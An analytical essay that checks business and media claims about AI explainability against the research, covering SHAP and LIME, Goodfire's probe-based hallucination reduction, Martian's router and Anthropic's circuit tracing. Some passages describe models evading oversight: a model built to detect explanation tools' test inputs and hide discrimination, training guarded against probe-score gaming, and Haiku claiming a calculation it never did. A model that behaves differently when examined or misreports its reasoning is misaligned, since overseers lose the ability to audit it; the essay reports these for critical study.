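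Researchers still work on attribution for language models. Zaïane and Goebel (2025) review explanations of individual outputs alongside mechanistic interpretability, and treat both as ways to build trust in language models. One practical approach is to score larger pieces of input. Many company chatbots retrieve documents and write an answer from them. In *From explainability to control*, an executive guide from the technology services firm UST, Masood (2026) argues that the useful question for such a system is which passages produced the answer. He recommends altering the retrieved passages and the prompt to find out. Five passages form only 32 combinations, so a company could test them all. It would learn which passage the answer depended on, but would still have to check whether that passage was true.

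### What a doctor can see

McKinsey writes that with SHAP a doctor can see "precisely why the model predicted a certain condition" for a patient. The example that follows makes a more modest and correct claim, that the doctor learns that age, medical history and recent test results influenced the prediction. SHAP shows how much each factor influenced the prediction, but not how the model combined them or whether the combination makes medical sense.

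The sizes of SHAP values can mislead when inputs overlap. Suppose two models predict diabetes, one from weight and the other from waist measurement, and their predictions agree for every real patient. A common form of SHAP gives all the credit to weight in the first model and all of it to waist in the second. Both explanations are right about their model, but a doctor who reads either one as a fact about the patient's illness will draw the wrong conclusion. This form of SHAP also assumes that inputs vary independently, as *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook chapter, points out. The method therefore runs the model on data for very heavy people with tiny waists, who don't appear in its training data.

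SHAP and LIME can also disagree when neither is wrong. Suppose a loan model deducts 20 points from anyone who earns less than £30,000, and an applicant earns £15,000. SHAP compares her with typical applicants and gives income a large negative score. LIME, if set to consider only very similar cases, gives income a score near zero, because earning £14,000 or £16,000 would not change the model's output. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and found that they often disagreed. Many of the data scientists they surveyed dealt with such conflicts using improvised rules. A hospital that installs one tool will see only one explanation, so it will not notice the disagreement.

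The guide makes a worse error a little earlier, when it says tools like SHAP and LIME can help to "determine whether the risk score is accurate and unbiased" in a model that predicts diabetes or heart disease. Neither calculation uses the true outcome. In the loan example above, SHAP produced its scores without information about whether the applicant would repay. To find out whether a risk score is accurate, a hospital has to compare predictions with what later happened to patients. The explanations can then help it find the cause of a failure. Google Cloud says explanations can reveal problems in the data that standard tests miss, but that they don't always show whether the fault lies in the model or the data.

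McKinsey could have included a warning without losing its audience. A year earlier, *Explainable AI* (2023), an industry white paper from AI Forum New Zealand, said in its executive summary that explanations of black-box models "are not always reliable and may be even misleading". Bain, a rival consultancy, also leaves this warning out and describes SHAP and LIME as "robust".

### Whether explanations make hiring fair

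McKinsey's boldest claim in the guide, because of the word "ensures", is that "Explainability ensures that hiring decisions are fair." An accurate explanation can describe an unfair decision. Suppose a recruitment model rejects every applicant with a career gap. If 20 of 200 male applicants and 80 of 200 female applicants have a gap, the model rejects 10 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. SHAP correctly attributes every rejection to the gap and gives sex no score, because sex is not an input.

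A recruiter can discover a sex disparity in rejections by counting them, without an explainability tool. SHAP then helps by identifying the career gap as the cause, and someone has to decide whether the gap is a relevant criterion. *Explainability*, a chapter in a textbook on machine learning in production, similarly treats explanations as one of several tools in a fairness audit.

McKinsey makes a similar promise about lending, saying that a global explanation, which covers all of a model's decisions, allows a bank "to confirm that the model aligns with fair-lending regulations". Popular tools often build this global view by averaging each input's scores across all cases, ignoring minus signs. *Summarize with Caution* (2022), a study of such summaries, calls the results "makeshift" because the underlying methods were not designed for this purpose.

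An average can hide the kind of treatment that a regulator looks for. Suppose a model deducts 40 points from everyone in one district, where 2 per cent of applicants live. SHAP gives those applicants about −39 for their address and everybody else about +1. The average size of the address score is only 1.6 points, so address would rank below an input that moves every applicant's score by 5 points. A compliance officer who looked only at the ranking would probably conclude that address hardly mattered.

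These failures can happen without bad intentions, but a dishonest supplier can also fool the tools deliberately. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how. Both tools test a model on artificial cases, so the researchers trained a detector to tell real records from the altered copies that the tools generate, and built it into a model. The model discriminated by a characteristic such as race when the record was real, but used a harmless feature when it was artificial. In tests on data about criminal defendants, crime in American communities and German loan applicants, the explanations often failed to reveal the discrimination, although SHAP was harder to fool than LIME.

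This trick matters to a company that buys a recruitment model and accepts the seller's SHAP charts as proof of fairness, and to a regulator who accepts such charts. A bank debugging its own model has little reason to fear it. Google Cloud tells its customers that attributions, like predictions, are open to adversarial attacks.

### The return on investment

McKinsey lists five areas in which explainability "can deliver a return": lower operational risk, compliance, continuous improvement, stakeholder confidence and adoption by users. It describes the benefits as "far more tangible than commonly thought" but gives no figure for any of them and names no company that measured its costs and returns. The costs are easier to identify because the guide recommends specialist staff, a centre of excellence, new tools and extra computing power.

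The guide's numbers come from two of McKinsey's own surveys. In one, 91 per cent of respondents doubted that their organisations were "very prepared" to adopt AI safely. In the other, which McKinsey published in May 2024, 40 per cent named explainability as a key risk of generative AI and 17 per cent said they were working to reduce it. These figures show that companies are worried, and perhaps that there is a market for advice, but not that companies benefit from following it.

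McKinsey's earlier article, *Why businesses need explainable AI*, comes closer to evidence. It reports that companies which attribute at least 20 per cent of their operating profit to AI are more likely than others to follow practices that support explainability. Explainability may have helped those companies succeed, but it is just as possible that companies which profit from AI can afford more specialists, or that well-run companies tend both to profit from AI and to follow these practices. A firm would learn more by introducing explanations in some branches before others and comparing errors, complaints and staff time.

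McKinsey expects doctors who see an explanation to trust a model's recommendations more, and counts this as a benefit, but more trust is harmful if the model is wrong. Masood gives executives better advice, which is to aim for explanations that help users rely on a system when it is strong and challenge it when it is weak.

### Where the guide is right

For credit scoring and similar tasks, SHAP is a reasonable choice. Jacquet and Iehl (2025) use it to interpret credit approvals by a model that combines many small decision trees. *Explainable AI in Finance*, published by CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, says that SHAP and LIME can help lenders justify approvals and refusals. American lenders have to tell rejected applicants the reasons for the decision. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* concludes that SHAP scores for a model with 200 decision trees contain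 enough information for such a notice, provided that the lender chooses the reference group carefully, sorts inputs into ranges that make the reasons intelligible, and documents the procedure.

The same chapter recommends a traditional scorecard, which people can read directly, wherever it is accurate enough. McKinsey mentions such models and gives a good example, a decision tree that predicts which employees may leave. But its advice on choosing tools mainly lists software for explaining models after training, so a reader could overlook the simpler option of buying a model that doesn't need it.

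McKinsey is also right that different people need different explanations. A developer looking for a fault can use a chart of SHAP scores. The rejected applicant in the first example would learn little from "income: −16", because it doesn't show how much more she would have to earn. A counterfactual explanation does, such as CFA Institute's example, "If income were $5,000 higher, the loan would be approved".

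Technical teams find it hard to design explanations for end users. *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (Omar, Nahar and colleagues, 2025) studied people doing this work and found that many did not meet the requirements. The researchers attributed this partly to a failure to imagine what non-technical readers would need. McKinsey's proposal to interview users first and include designers in the team addresses that problem. Officials also need help with the tools. In February 2026, Sheh's *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* introduced American insurance regulators to SHAP, including how to interpret the scores and what to use instead.

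### UST's executive view

Masood avoids McKinsey's main error. He divides explainability into four "lenses": scores for inputs, mechanistic interpretability, models that people can read directly, and explanations of whole systems and their users. He says that in complex models input scores often give "a correlational summary rather than a faithful account of the internal computation", and that people frequently read too much into them. He also warns executives not to treat a chatbot's written reasoning as a view of its internal process, and all of these points are close to the research.

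His account of mechanistic interpretability is mostly careful too. He reports evidence from Anthropic that Claude processes some concepts in a shared way across languages, which matches Anthropic's finding of features common to English, French and Chinese. He says the methods rely on approximations and much manual work, and are "not yet a turnkey governance layer".

Masood goes further, calling mechanistic interpretability "the only lens that can plausibly support targeted internal control" of the most advanced models. The statement is partly true by definition, since nobody can adjust a model's internals without working on them. But control doesn't require the understanding the field seeks. The researchers who made Llama 2 more or less sycophantic needed only the average difference between pairs of answers. Companies can also control a model's behavior from outside, through further training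 or limits on the tools an agent may use, and Masood himself recommends such limits.

Masood drops most of his caution in the final paragraph, where UST offers to "apply mechanistic interpretability techniques to audit and control frontier models" for clients. In the journal version of their review, published in September 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still said that the field had to solve many open problems before it could deliver many of its practical benefits. A more immediate obstacle is that a client who rents a closed model normally cannot give UST access to its activations. UST could do this work on an open model or with the developer's cooperation, but its offer mentions neither condition. One question Masood suggests executives ask before approving a system is "Which behaviors can we actually intervene on, not just describe?", which a client could also ask UST before signing.

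## Vendors' announcements: Goodfire's halved hallucinations and Martian's interpretable router

Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, does its own interpretability research and sells tools that use it, whereas the service UST offered its clients depends on other people's research. In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had halved a language model's hallucinations, and soon afterwards it published a detailed paper. The paper supports that figure for a system in which probes monitor the model and interrupt it as it writes. The improvement is much smaller without the probes, which most retellings leave out.

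In 2023 Martian, which sells software for choosing among language models, called its product the "first commercial application of mechanistic interpretability". Customers could not check this by using the product, because the claim concerned how it worked inside.

### How Goodfire's method works

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it make many attempts at a task and using an automatic procedure to make the high-scoring ones more likely. It works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily score an answer. Scoring a biography takes more work, because a person or program has to look up every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that work by taking scores from the model's own activations. Earlier studies had found that activations often contain information about whether a claim is true, even when the model gets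 it wrong.

The Goodfire team used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google that is small by current standards. Their procedure had five steps.

1. Gemma answered about 21,000 factual questions in detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about 65 checkable claims in each answer and looked them up on the web. It judged 23 per cent of them unsupported.
2. The researchers trained two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds the claims in an answer, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be unsupported.
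3. They showed Gemma its unsupported claims and asked it to keep, correct or withdraw each one. Gemini graded the corrections and withdrawals, and the researchers trained two more probes to predict those grades. At this stage only 15 per cent of Gemma's corrections succeeded.
4. They then trained Gemma by reinforcement learning. Each time the first pair of probes flagged a claim, Gemma wrote 32 attempts at a repair. The second pair scored the attempts, and Gemma itself checked that they were readable and specific.
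5. When the finished system answers a question, the probes keep watching. If a claim looks doubtful, the model writes up to 32 repairs, the software inserts the best one into the answer, and the model continues from there.

A user of the finished system would see sentences break off with "actually, let me check that," followed by a correction or a withdrawal of the claim.

A model trained against a probe may learn to raise its probe score without improving. The researchers therefore ran the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the repairs. The model in training could raise its score only by changing its words, since changes to its own activations didn't affect the frozen copy. After training, the probes still identified good repairs about equally well from either model's activations. Prasad and colleagues say this protection might weaken with further training.

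### What the 58 per cent measures

The team tested the system on 999 new questions about people, medicine, law and citations. The baseline was the original Gemma answering without probes. The table gives averages over three runs, calculated by applying the paper's formula to its results.

| System | Unsupported claims left per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained Gemma alone | 15.8 | 10% |
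| Original Gemma with probes and inserted repairs | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained Gemma with probes and inserted repairs | 7.4 | 58% |

The formula for the last row counts the errors that the model writes, adds the true claims that it spoils after a false alarm, and subtracts the errors that it repairs:

(9.6 + 0.9 − 3.1) ÷ 17.5 = 0.42, a reduction of 58 per cent

A buyer can't tell from a relative reduction how many errors remain. The original Gemma made about 64 checkable claims per answer, and 28 per cent of them were unsupported. The full system makes about 59, of which 12 or 13 per cent are unsupported, or about one in eight. In a model that began with 20 errors per 1,000 claims, the same reduction would leave about eight. A hospital might accept that model and reject the Gemma system, although a vendor could truthfully advertise "58 per cent fewer hallucinations" for both.

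Prasad and colleagues divide the 58 points into three parts. Ten come from the trained model making fewer errors unprompted, 13 from the repairs themselves, and 35 from the effect of inserted repairs on the rest of the answer. A model that corrects a wrong date early on does not base later claims on it, and it may also become more careful in general. Much of this effect needs no special training. In its blog post *Features as Rewards*, which has the same title as the paper, Goodfire reports that inserting repairs cut later errors by 24.9 per cent even with the untrained model.

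The probes missed 44 per cent of the errors. Of those they caught, the model corrected 22 per cent, properly withdrew 36 per cent and mishandled the rest. The combined 58 per cent success rate includes withdrawals, which is reasonable, but a withdrawal doesn't give users the information they asked for.

Training also made the model too willing to back down. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the untrained Gemma kept it in 29 to 44 per cent of cases, while the trained model almost never did. The formula deducts this damage, but wrongly withdrawing one claim can spoil a whole answer. In one test the model was writing about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. It correctly fixed an early mistake, then wrote that it had never heard of the case, and for the rest of the answer kept making statements about it and retracting them. Derailments of this kind,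 which would matter to a law firm considering the system, occurred in about 3 per cent of answers. The researchers expect a stronger model with more suitable training to avoid them.

Gemini supplied both the labels that trained the probes and the grades in the final test, so the system may partly have learned to produce answers that Gemini grades well. The researchers acknowledge the overlap and checked more than 500 examples by hand. A test graded by a different model or by human experts would be stronger evidence.

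The paper has better baselines than many. In one comparison, the untrained Gemma wrote 256 repairs for each flagged error, and the researchers chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's own written ratings. The probes picked a successful repair about 34 per cent of the time, and the ratings about 22 per cent. The activations therefore provided information that the written ratings did not. The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled repairs, which reduced hallucinations by a total of 39 per cent in a single run, well short of 58 per cent.

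Goodfire's claim of "no degradation on standard benchmarks" in its blog post is nearly right. The trained model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and the other nine scores moved by a point or less. However, these scores are for the trained model, while most of the 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations comes from the probes and the inserted repairs.

Goodfire argues in the post that success with hallucinations is a reason to expect success on other tasks that are hard to score. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 study of a robot-control model, reports a contrary result. Researchers used sparse-autoencoder features to choose among possible actions. The chosen actions scored much higher on those features, but the robot did not succeed more often. The experiment involved no training and used a different kind of model, so it hardly counts against the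 hallucination result, but it does show that each new use needs its own test.

### What the cost figure compares

The claim that the method costs a ninetieth as much as the alternative is about training. Prasad and colleagues compared two ways of scoring repairs over the first 300 steps:

- Gemini with web search: 32,768 repairs × 300 steps × $0.035 = $344,064
- Probes: 12.43 hours × 128 graphics processors × $2.40 = about $3,818

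The first figure is an estimate, because nobody ran the expensive version. It includes only the fee for web searches, so the real bill would probably have been higher. However, the researchers point out that Gemini's scores might have been good enough to train the model in fewer steps, which would have lowered the bill. Probe scores are cheaper, but the comparison can't show that they train a model equally well.

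The second figure leaves out the cost of making the probes. Gemini, again using web search, graded about 659,000 repairs to provide their training labels. At the same $0.035 each, that comes to about $23,000. Including this cost reduces the advantage in a single training run from 90 times to about 13. A company that reused the probes in many runs would get closer to 90. Goodfire's blog post puts the cost of the whole training run at roughly $2,500, which is less than the paper gives for the scoring alone.

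The full system costs more to run than plain Gemma because it writes about 200 trial repairs for a typical answer, so a buyer could easily misread "90 times cheaper" as meaning a cheaper chatbot. Most of that expense is avoidable, since the paper's results still show a reduction in hallucinations of about 57 per cent with one attempt per flagged claim.

### How the claim changed as others repeated it

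Goodfire first announced the result on 5 February 2026 in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, a post about raising $150 million. The research post came six days later, so journalists who covered the funding the day it was announced had no detailed account to check the claim against.

The funding post states that Goodfire "reduced hallucinations in an LLM by half using interpretability-informed training". The paper's figure is higher, at 58 per cent. Crediting training is partly fair, because it cut the monitored system's errors from 12.0 to 7.4 per answer. But a customer who received only the trained model, without the monitoring, would get a 10 per cent improvement.

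A second passage in the funding post is harder to defend. Goodfire writes that interpretability lets it intervene on the specific parts of a model that correspond to an unwanted behaviour, and gives the hallucination result as its example. But in that work the probes scored text, and a standard training algorithm then adjusted the model. Goodfire's own research post explains that the probes only "observe and evaluate". Pulse 2.0's *Goodfire*, a business-news article about the funding, repeats the funding post's claim that the company retrains behaviour by targeting internal components. A reader would conclude that engineers had found the part of Gemma that hallucinates and repaired it.

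Investors' posts broadened the claim. Work-Bench, a venture capital firm that had backed Goodfire from the start, copied the funding post almost word for word but wrote that the company had "cut LLM hallucinations in half", where Goodfire had written "in an LLM". The change makes a result for one model sound like a result for language models in general. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*, written for an earlier funding round, credits Goodfire with making "brain surgery" on neural networks possible. Readers of that phrase would have been more likely to misunderstand the later result the way Pulse 2.0 did.

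SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) credits the result to a different product than the funding post it was based on does. The article describes two parts of Goodfire's platform, one for training models and one for monitoring them in use, and mentions the halved hallucinations under monitoring. This happens to be no less accurate than the post's version, because the paper shows that the result needs both parts. The article also attributes the claim to the company and limits it to "one recent project", two useful qualifications that Work-Bench dropped.

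The same article describes a language model as consisting of "code snippets called artificial neurons". In fact the same few lines of code compute every neuron, and neurons differ only in their parameters, which nobody writes by hand. The mistake matters because if models consisted of code snippets, a hallucination would be a bug that an engineer could find and correct by reading the code. The article ends by saying Goodfire will spend the money on "interoperability" research, presumably a slip for interpretability.

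The paper is partly to blame for the most common omission, which is that the 58 per cent reduction applies when the model runs together with the probes. This condition appears in the abstract and in the first paragraph of results in Goodfire's research post. In the paper's list of contributions, however, the researchers leave it out and write that their approach produces a model "58% less likely to hallucinate than the original". Someone who summarised the paper from that list would repeat the omission without misreading anything. *AI Self-Correction Cuts LLM Hallucinations 58%*, published by Quantum Zeitgeist, also credits the whole reduction to the trained model, though it correctly reports the cost figure as a cost per scored repair.

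### The Alzheimer's biomarkers

In the funding post, Goodfire also says it identified a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease) by studying a model built by Prima Mente, a health-care company. The model looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA circulating in the blood. Goodfire calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a large general-purpose model. Work-Bench repeats the claim as fact.

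SiliconANGLE is more informative, reporting Goodfire's explanation that the model relied mainly on the length of the DNA fragments. But it also says that existing literature had no data on the diagnostic significance of fragment length. That is too broad, because cancer researchers have used the lengths of these fragments for years. Only their application to Alzheimer's can be new.

Finding out what a model relies on is a good use of interpretability. It can give biologists an idea they would not have had, and it is an early step towards a biomarker. Fragment length can also depend on how a clinic collects and stores blood. If samples from patients and healthy volunteers came from different clinics, a model could separate the two groups by length without learning anything about the disease. Researchers rule this out by measuring fragment length in new patients from other clinics. Neither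 the funding post nor the two retellings gives the number of patients or the accuracy of a test based on length, so an investor could not tell from them how close the finding was to a biomarker.

### Goodfire's work with OpenAI

The February funding round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. Later in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for at least four times as much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. A companion newsletter, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, says the talks were about "a possible acquisition or partnership" and that Altman was particularly interested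 in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata. The hallucination paper may therefore have had little to do with the price.

On 16 November OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says their job is to "independently evaluate model alignment, safeguards, and monitoring systems". Their roles differ, according to the details quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo Research will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, will set its own priorities in searching a large training run for misbehaviour. Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish what it learns as the work goes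 on.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, welcomes the help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable another way. Others doubted how much access all four would get. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

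A customer or official who reads that Goodfire "assessed" an OpenAI model should therefore ask what kind of assessment it was. A supplier that helps a developer debug its training can do very useful work, perhaps more useful than an inspection, but it is in a weaker position to tell the public that the result is safe, especially after talks about a sale. OpenAI's rules for the programme do cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The arrangement also lets Goodfire try its methods on some of the most capable models in the world, which it could not do in the hallucination paper.

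### What Martian's router does

Martian's product is a model router, software that decides which language model should answer each question. Routing saves money because large models cost more and many questions don't need them. Suppose a company has 700 easy questions and 300 hard ones, and a small model costs 1p per question while a large one costs 10p. Sending every question to the large model would cost £100. Sending the easy ones to the small model instead would reduce the model bill to £37.

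| | Correct on easy questions | Correct on hard questions | Total correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 665 | 135 | 800 | £10 |
| Large model only | 679 | 225 | 904 | £100 |
| Perfect router | 665 | 225 | 890 | £37 |

These figures are invented, but they show why companies want routers. The router saves £63 and produces 14 fewer correct answers. A real router will sometimes misclassify a hard question as easy, so its value depends on how well it predicts which model will succeed.

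Such predictions don't require any knowledge of what happens inside the models. A router can record how well each model answered earlier questions, then use the results on similar questions to predict how each model will do on a new one. *RouterBench* (2024), a paper by Martian staff and university colleagues, tests routers of this type. The researchers collected more than 400,000 answers from different models. One of their routers looked up similar past questions, and another used a small neural network to predict each model's performance from the question. Both worked from the text of the question and the record of results. The paper is useful for studying routing, but it is not evidence that interpretability improves it.

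Martian called its technique "model mapping" and said it turned black-box models into a more interpretable form. That description is hard to reconcile with a router that chooses among closed commercial models, whose activations Martian normally could not read. Martian could have examined open models and applied what it learned to closed ones, but then it would need to show that the findings also held for the closed models.

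Interpretability could help a router in principle. Goodfire's probes estimate from activations whether a claim is likely to be wrong, and a router could use a similar probe on a small open model to decide when to pass a question to a larger one. To support its claim, Martian would need to compare two routers trained on the same past results, one with access to models' internals and one without. If the first chose better, the improvement would be due to interpretability. Lower costs alone would not support the claim, because a router that doesn't use interpretability can also reduce them.

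In September 2024 the consulting firm Accenture announced that it had invested in Martian and presented the deal as a way to bring routing to its clients. VentureBeat, a technology news site, also covered the deal as a story about routing in large companies. The investment is evidence that Accenture expected demand for routers, but neither the investment nor the article is evidence of where the router's predictions come from. That may not matter to a client who only wants lower costs, since a trial on the client's own questions would show whether the router saves money. It does matter to a bank that picks this router over a rival because it believes Martian can explain the models' behaviour to a regulator.

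### The dispute over the word "mechanistic"

Martian's claim is hard to refute partly because researchers disagree about what "mechanistic" means. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe four uses of the term in *Mechanistic?* (2024). The strictest covers only research that explains a model through its causal mechanisms. A looser technical use covers any research on a model's internals, including its activations. The other two are social. Some people use the term for the work of a community that grew up around AI safety and was fairly separate from older research on interpreting language models. Others use it for all interpretability research.

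The disagreement is about credit as well as definitions. Researchers in the older tradition had been training probes and studying the internals of language models for years before the newer community became prominent, and some of them resent seeing similar work presented as a new field. Goodfire makes this kind of claim in a post about its previous funding round, saying its researchers "helped found the field of mechanistic interpretability".

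Whether Goodfire's result counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on the definition. MemU's *Goodfire Uses Interpretability to Reduce Hallucinations*, a blog post from a company that sells memory software for AI agents, presents the paper as proof that "mechanistic interpretability can directly reduce hallucinations". This is right in the loose technical sense, because the probes read activations. But in a post about reasoning models, Goodfire defines mechanistic interpretability as the effort to understand how networks process information "by reverse-engineering their internal components". By that definition MemU's claim is doubtful, because the hallucination probes detect that a claim is probably false without explaining how Gemma came to make it. Prasad and colleagues never use the term mechanistic interpretability when describing their method, and they write that the mechanisms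 behind the improvement remain elusive.

The case for calling Martian's router mechanistic is weaker. A router that works only from questions and past results meets neither technical definition and would count as mechanistic only in the broadest social sense, if at all. The label is less useful to a buyer than knowing whether the product reads the model's activations and what gets worse if that part is switched off. Goodfire reports both for its probes in its paper.

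Martian later published research that fits the term better. Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, trained a mapping from one model's activations to another's and used it to transfer steering directions. A direction that made one model refuse harmful requests could then have a similar effect in the other. The experiments covered open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. This is interpretability research by either technical definition, or close to it, and it suggests that the company was seriously interested in the field. But it came about two years after the claim, and it concerns changing what models do rather than predicting which of them will answer a question best.

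## Circuit tracing in the trade press and on a list of breakthrough technologies

On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, its method for drawing attribution graphs. Journalists covered the findings within days. The following January a magazine put mechanistic interpretability on its annual list of breakthrough technologies, and commercial websites soon cited the list as proof that companies can now see how their AI systems work. The papers support a much narrower claim, and most of the journalists were more careful than these websites.

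### How researchers trace a circuit

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between words, and a block of artificial neurons then processes the information at each word. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the neurons with a second network that is easier to interpret, called a cross-layer transcoder. They trained it to predict the output of each block of neurons using as few features as possible. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which only rewrites an activation, a transcoder replaces a step of the computation. Each of its features takes input from the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

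The replacement model is the original model with its neurons swapped for the transcoder. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. On a still smaller test model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, and the test left out the easiest cases.

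The researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They copy the original model's attention and add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match even if the features have learned the wrong steps, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

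An attribution graph explains why the model chose one particular next token. Its nodes are features, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs. The strength of the arrow from one feature, s, to another, t, is

arrow from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows. In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "capital" feature and 0.8 from an error node. Half of the total of 4.0 comes from the "Texas" feature, and a fifth comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

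Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Researchers then sort the remaining features by hand into labelled groups, which form the boxes in the published diagrams.

The labels researchers give to features can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could test addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can check a feature for refusing harmful requests as thoroughly.

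### From Dallas to Austin

The second paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

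Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step. But the graph also contained direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut.

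Such tests are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the effect was largest. In a broader check, they switched off individual features and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

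Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and their published examples are all successes. The figure is a rough impression, but it means that a company worried about a particular answer cannot assume the method will explain it. The other three quarters of the prompts did not necessarily produce false explanations.

One reason the graphs fail is that they don't explain how the model's attention patterns are formed. Haiku correctly chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature active on option B, but not how it identified B as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless". The same problem could well affect business tasks that resemble multiple-choice questions, such as sorting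 complaints into categories.

### Anthropic's summary and the coverage of 2025

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post for general readers, came out on the same day as the papers. It acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. But it omits that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, so its readers would not know how often those hours produce nothing useful.

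The post also simplifies the examples. Anthropic omits the shortcut when it writes that Claude reaches "Austin" by combining facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". In another experiment, Haiku had to rhyme with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the line ended in "habit". Anthropic concludes that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". In the paper, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They could not tell whether the model had no plan in the other poems or their tools had missed it.

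Anthropic's post and three of the longer articles about the research treated the limits as follows.

| Limit in the papers | Anthropic | Kahn, Fortune | VentureBeat | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful on about a quarter of prompts | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Captures only part of the computation | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Doesn't explain attention | Omitted | Kept | Omitted | Omitted |
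| Hours of work for a short prompt | Kept | Kept | "Labor-intensive" | Kept |
| Planned words in about half of the poems | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | "Often" |
| Shortcut from Dallas to Austin | Omitted | Example not used | Omitted | Example not used |

Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, is more careful than Anthropic about attention. He explains that the method does not capture how the model shifts its focus between parts of a prompt, and that this may be critical. His opening alone gives a different impression, because he reports there a fundamental breakthrough in understanding "exactly how large language models" work.

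Kahn also reversed one of the findings. The researchers asked Haiku for the cosine of 23,423, which it could not easily calculate. It claimed to have done the calculation, but they found no sign of one. Kahn writes that the model invents its reasoning when it gets "an easier question" that it can answer almost instantly. An executive who believed this might draw the wrong lesson from the experiment, distrusting written reasoning on simple tasks and relying on it for hard ones.

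IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* mixes up two versions of a test. When Haiku received a hint about the answer, it worked backwards from the hint, which is itself a computation, but IBM writes that in this case "no actual computation had taken place". Lindsey and colleagues say that even in the version without a hint, they cannot rule out a calculation that their tools missed.

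IBM's opening makes a more important error for buyers when it claims that researchers are watching these processes "in real time". Researchers build the graph after the model has produced its output, and IBM says later in the article that a short prompt can take hours. The article ends with links to IBM's AI governance software and consulting. A customer who remembered only the opening could easily expect a live monitor, which neither paper offers.

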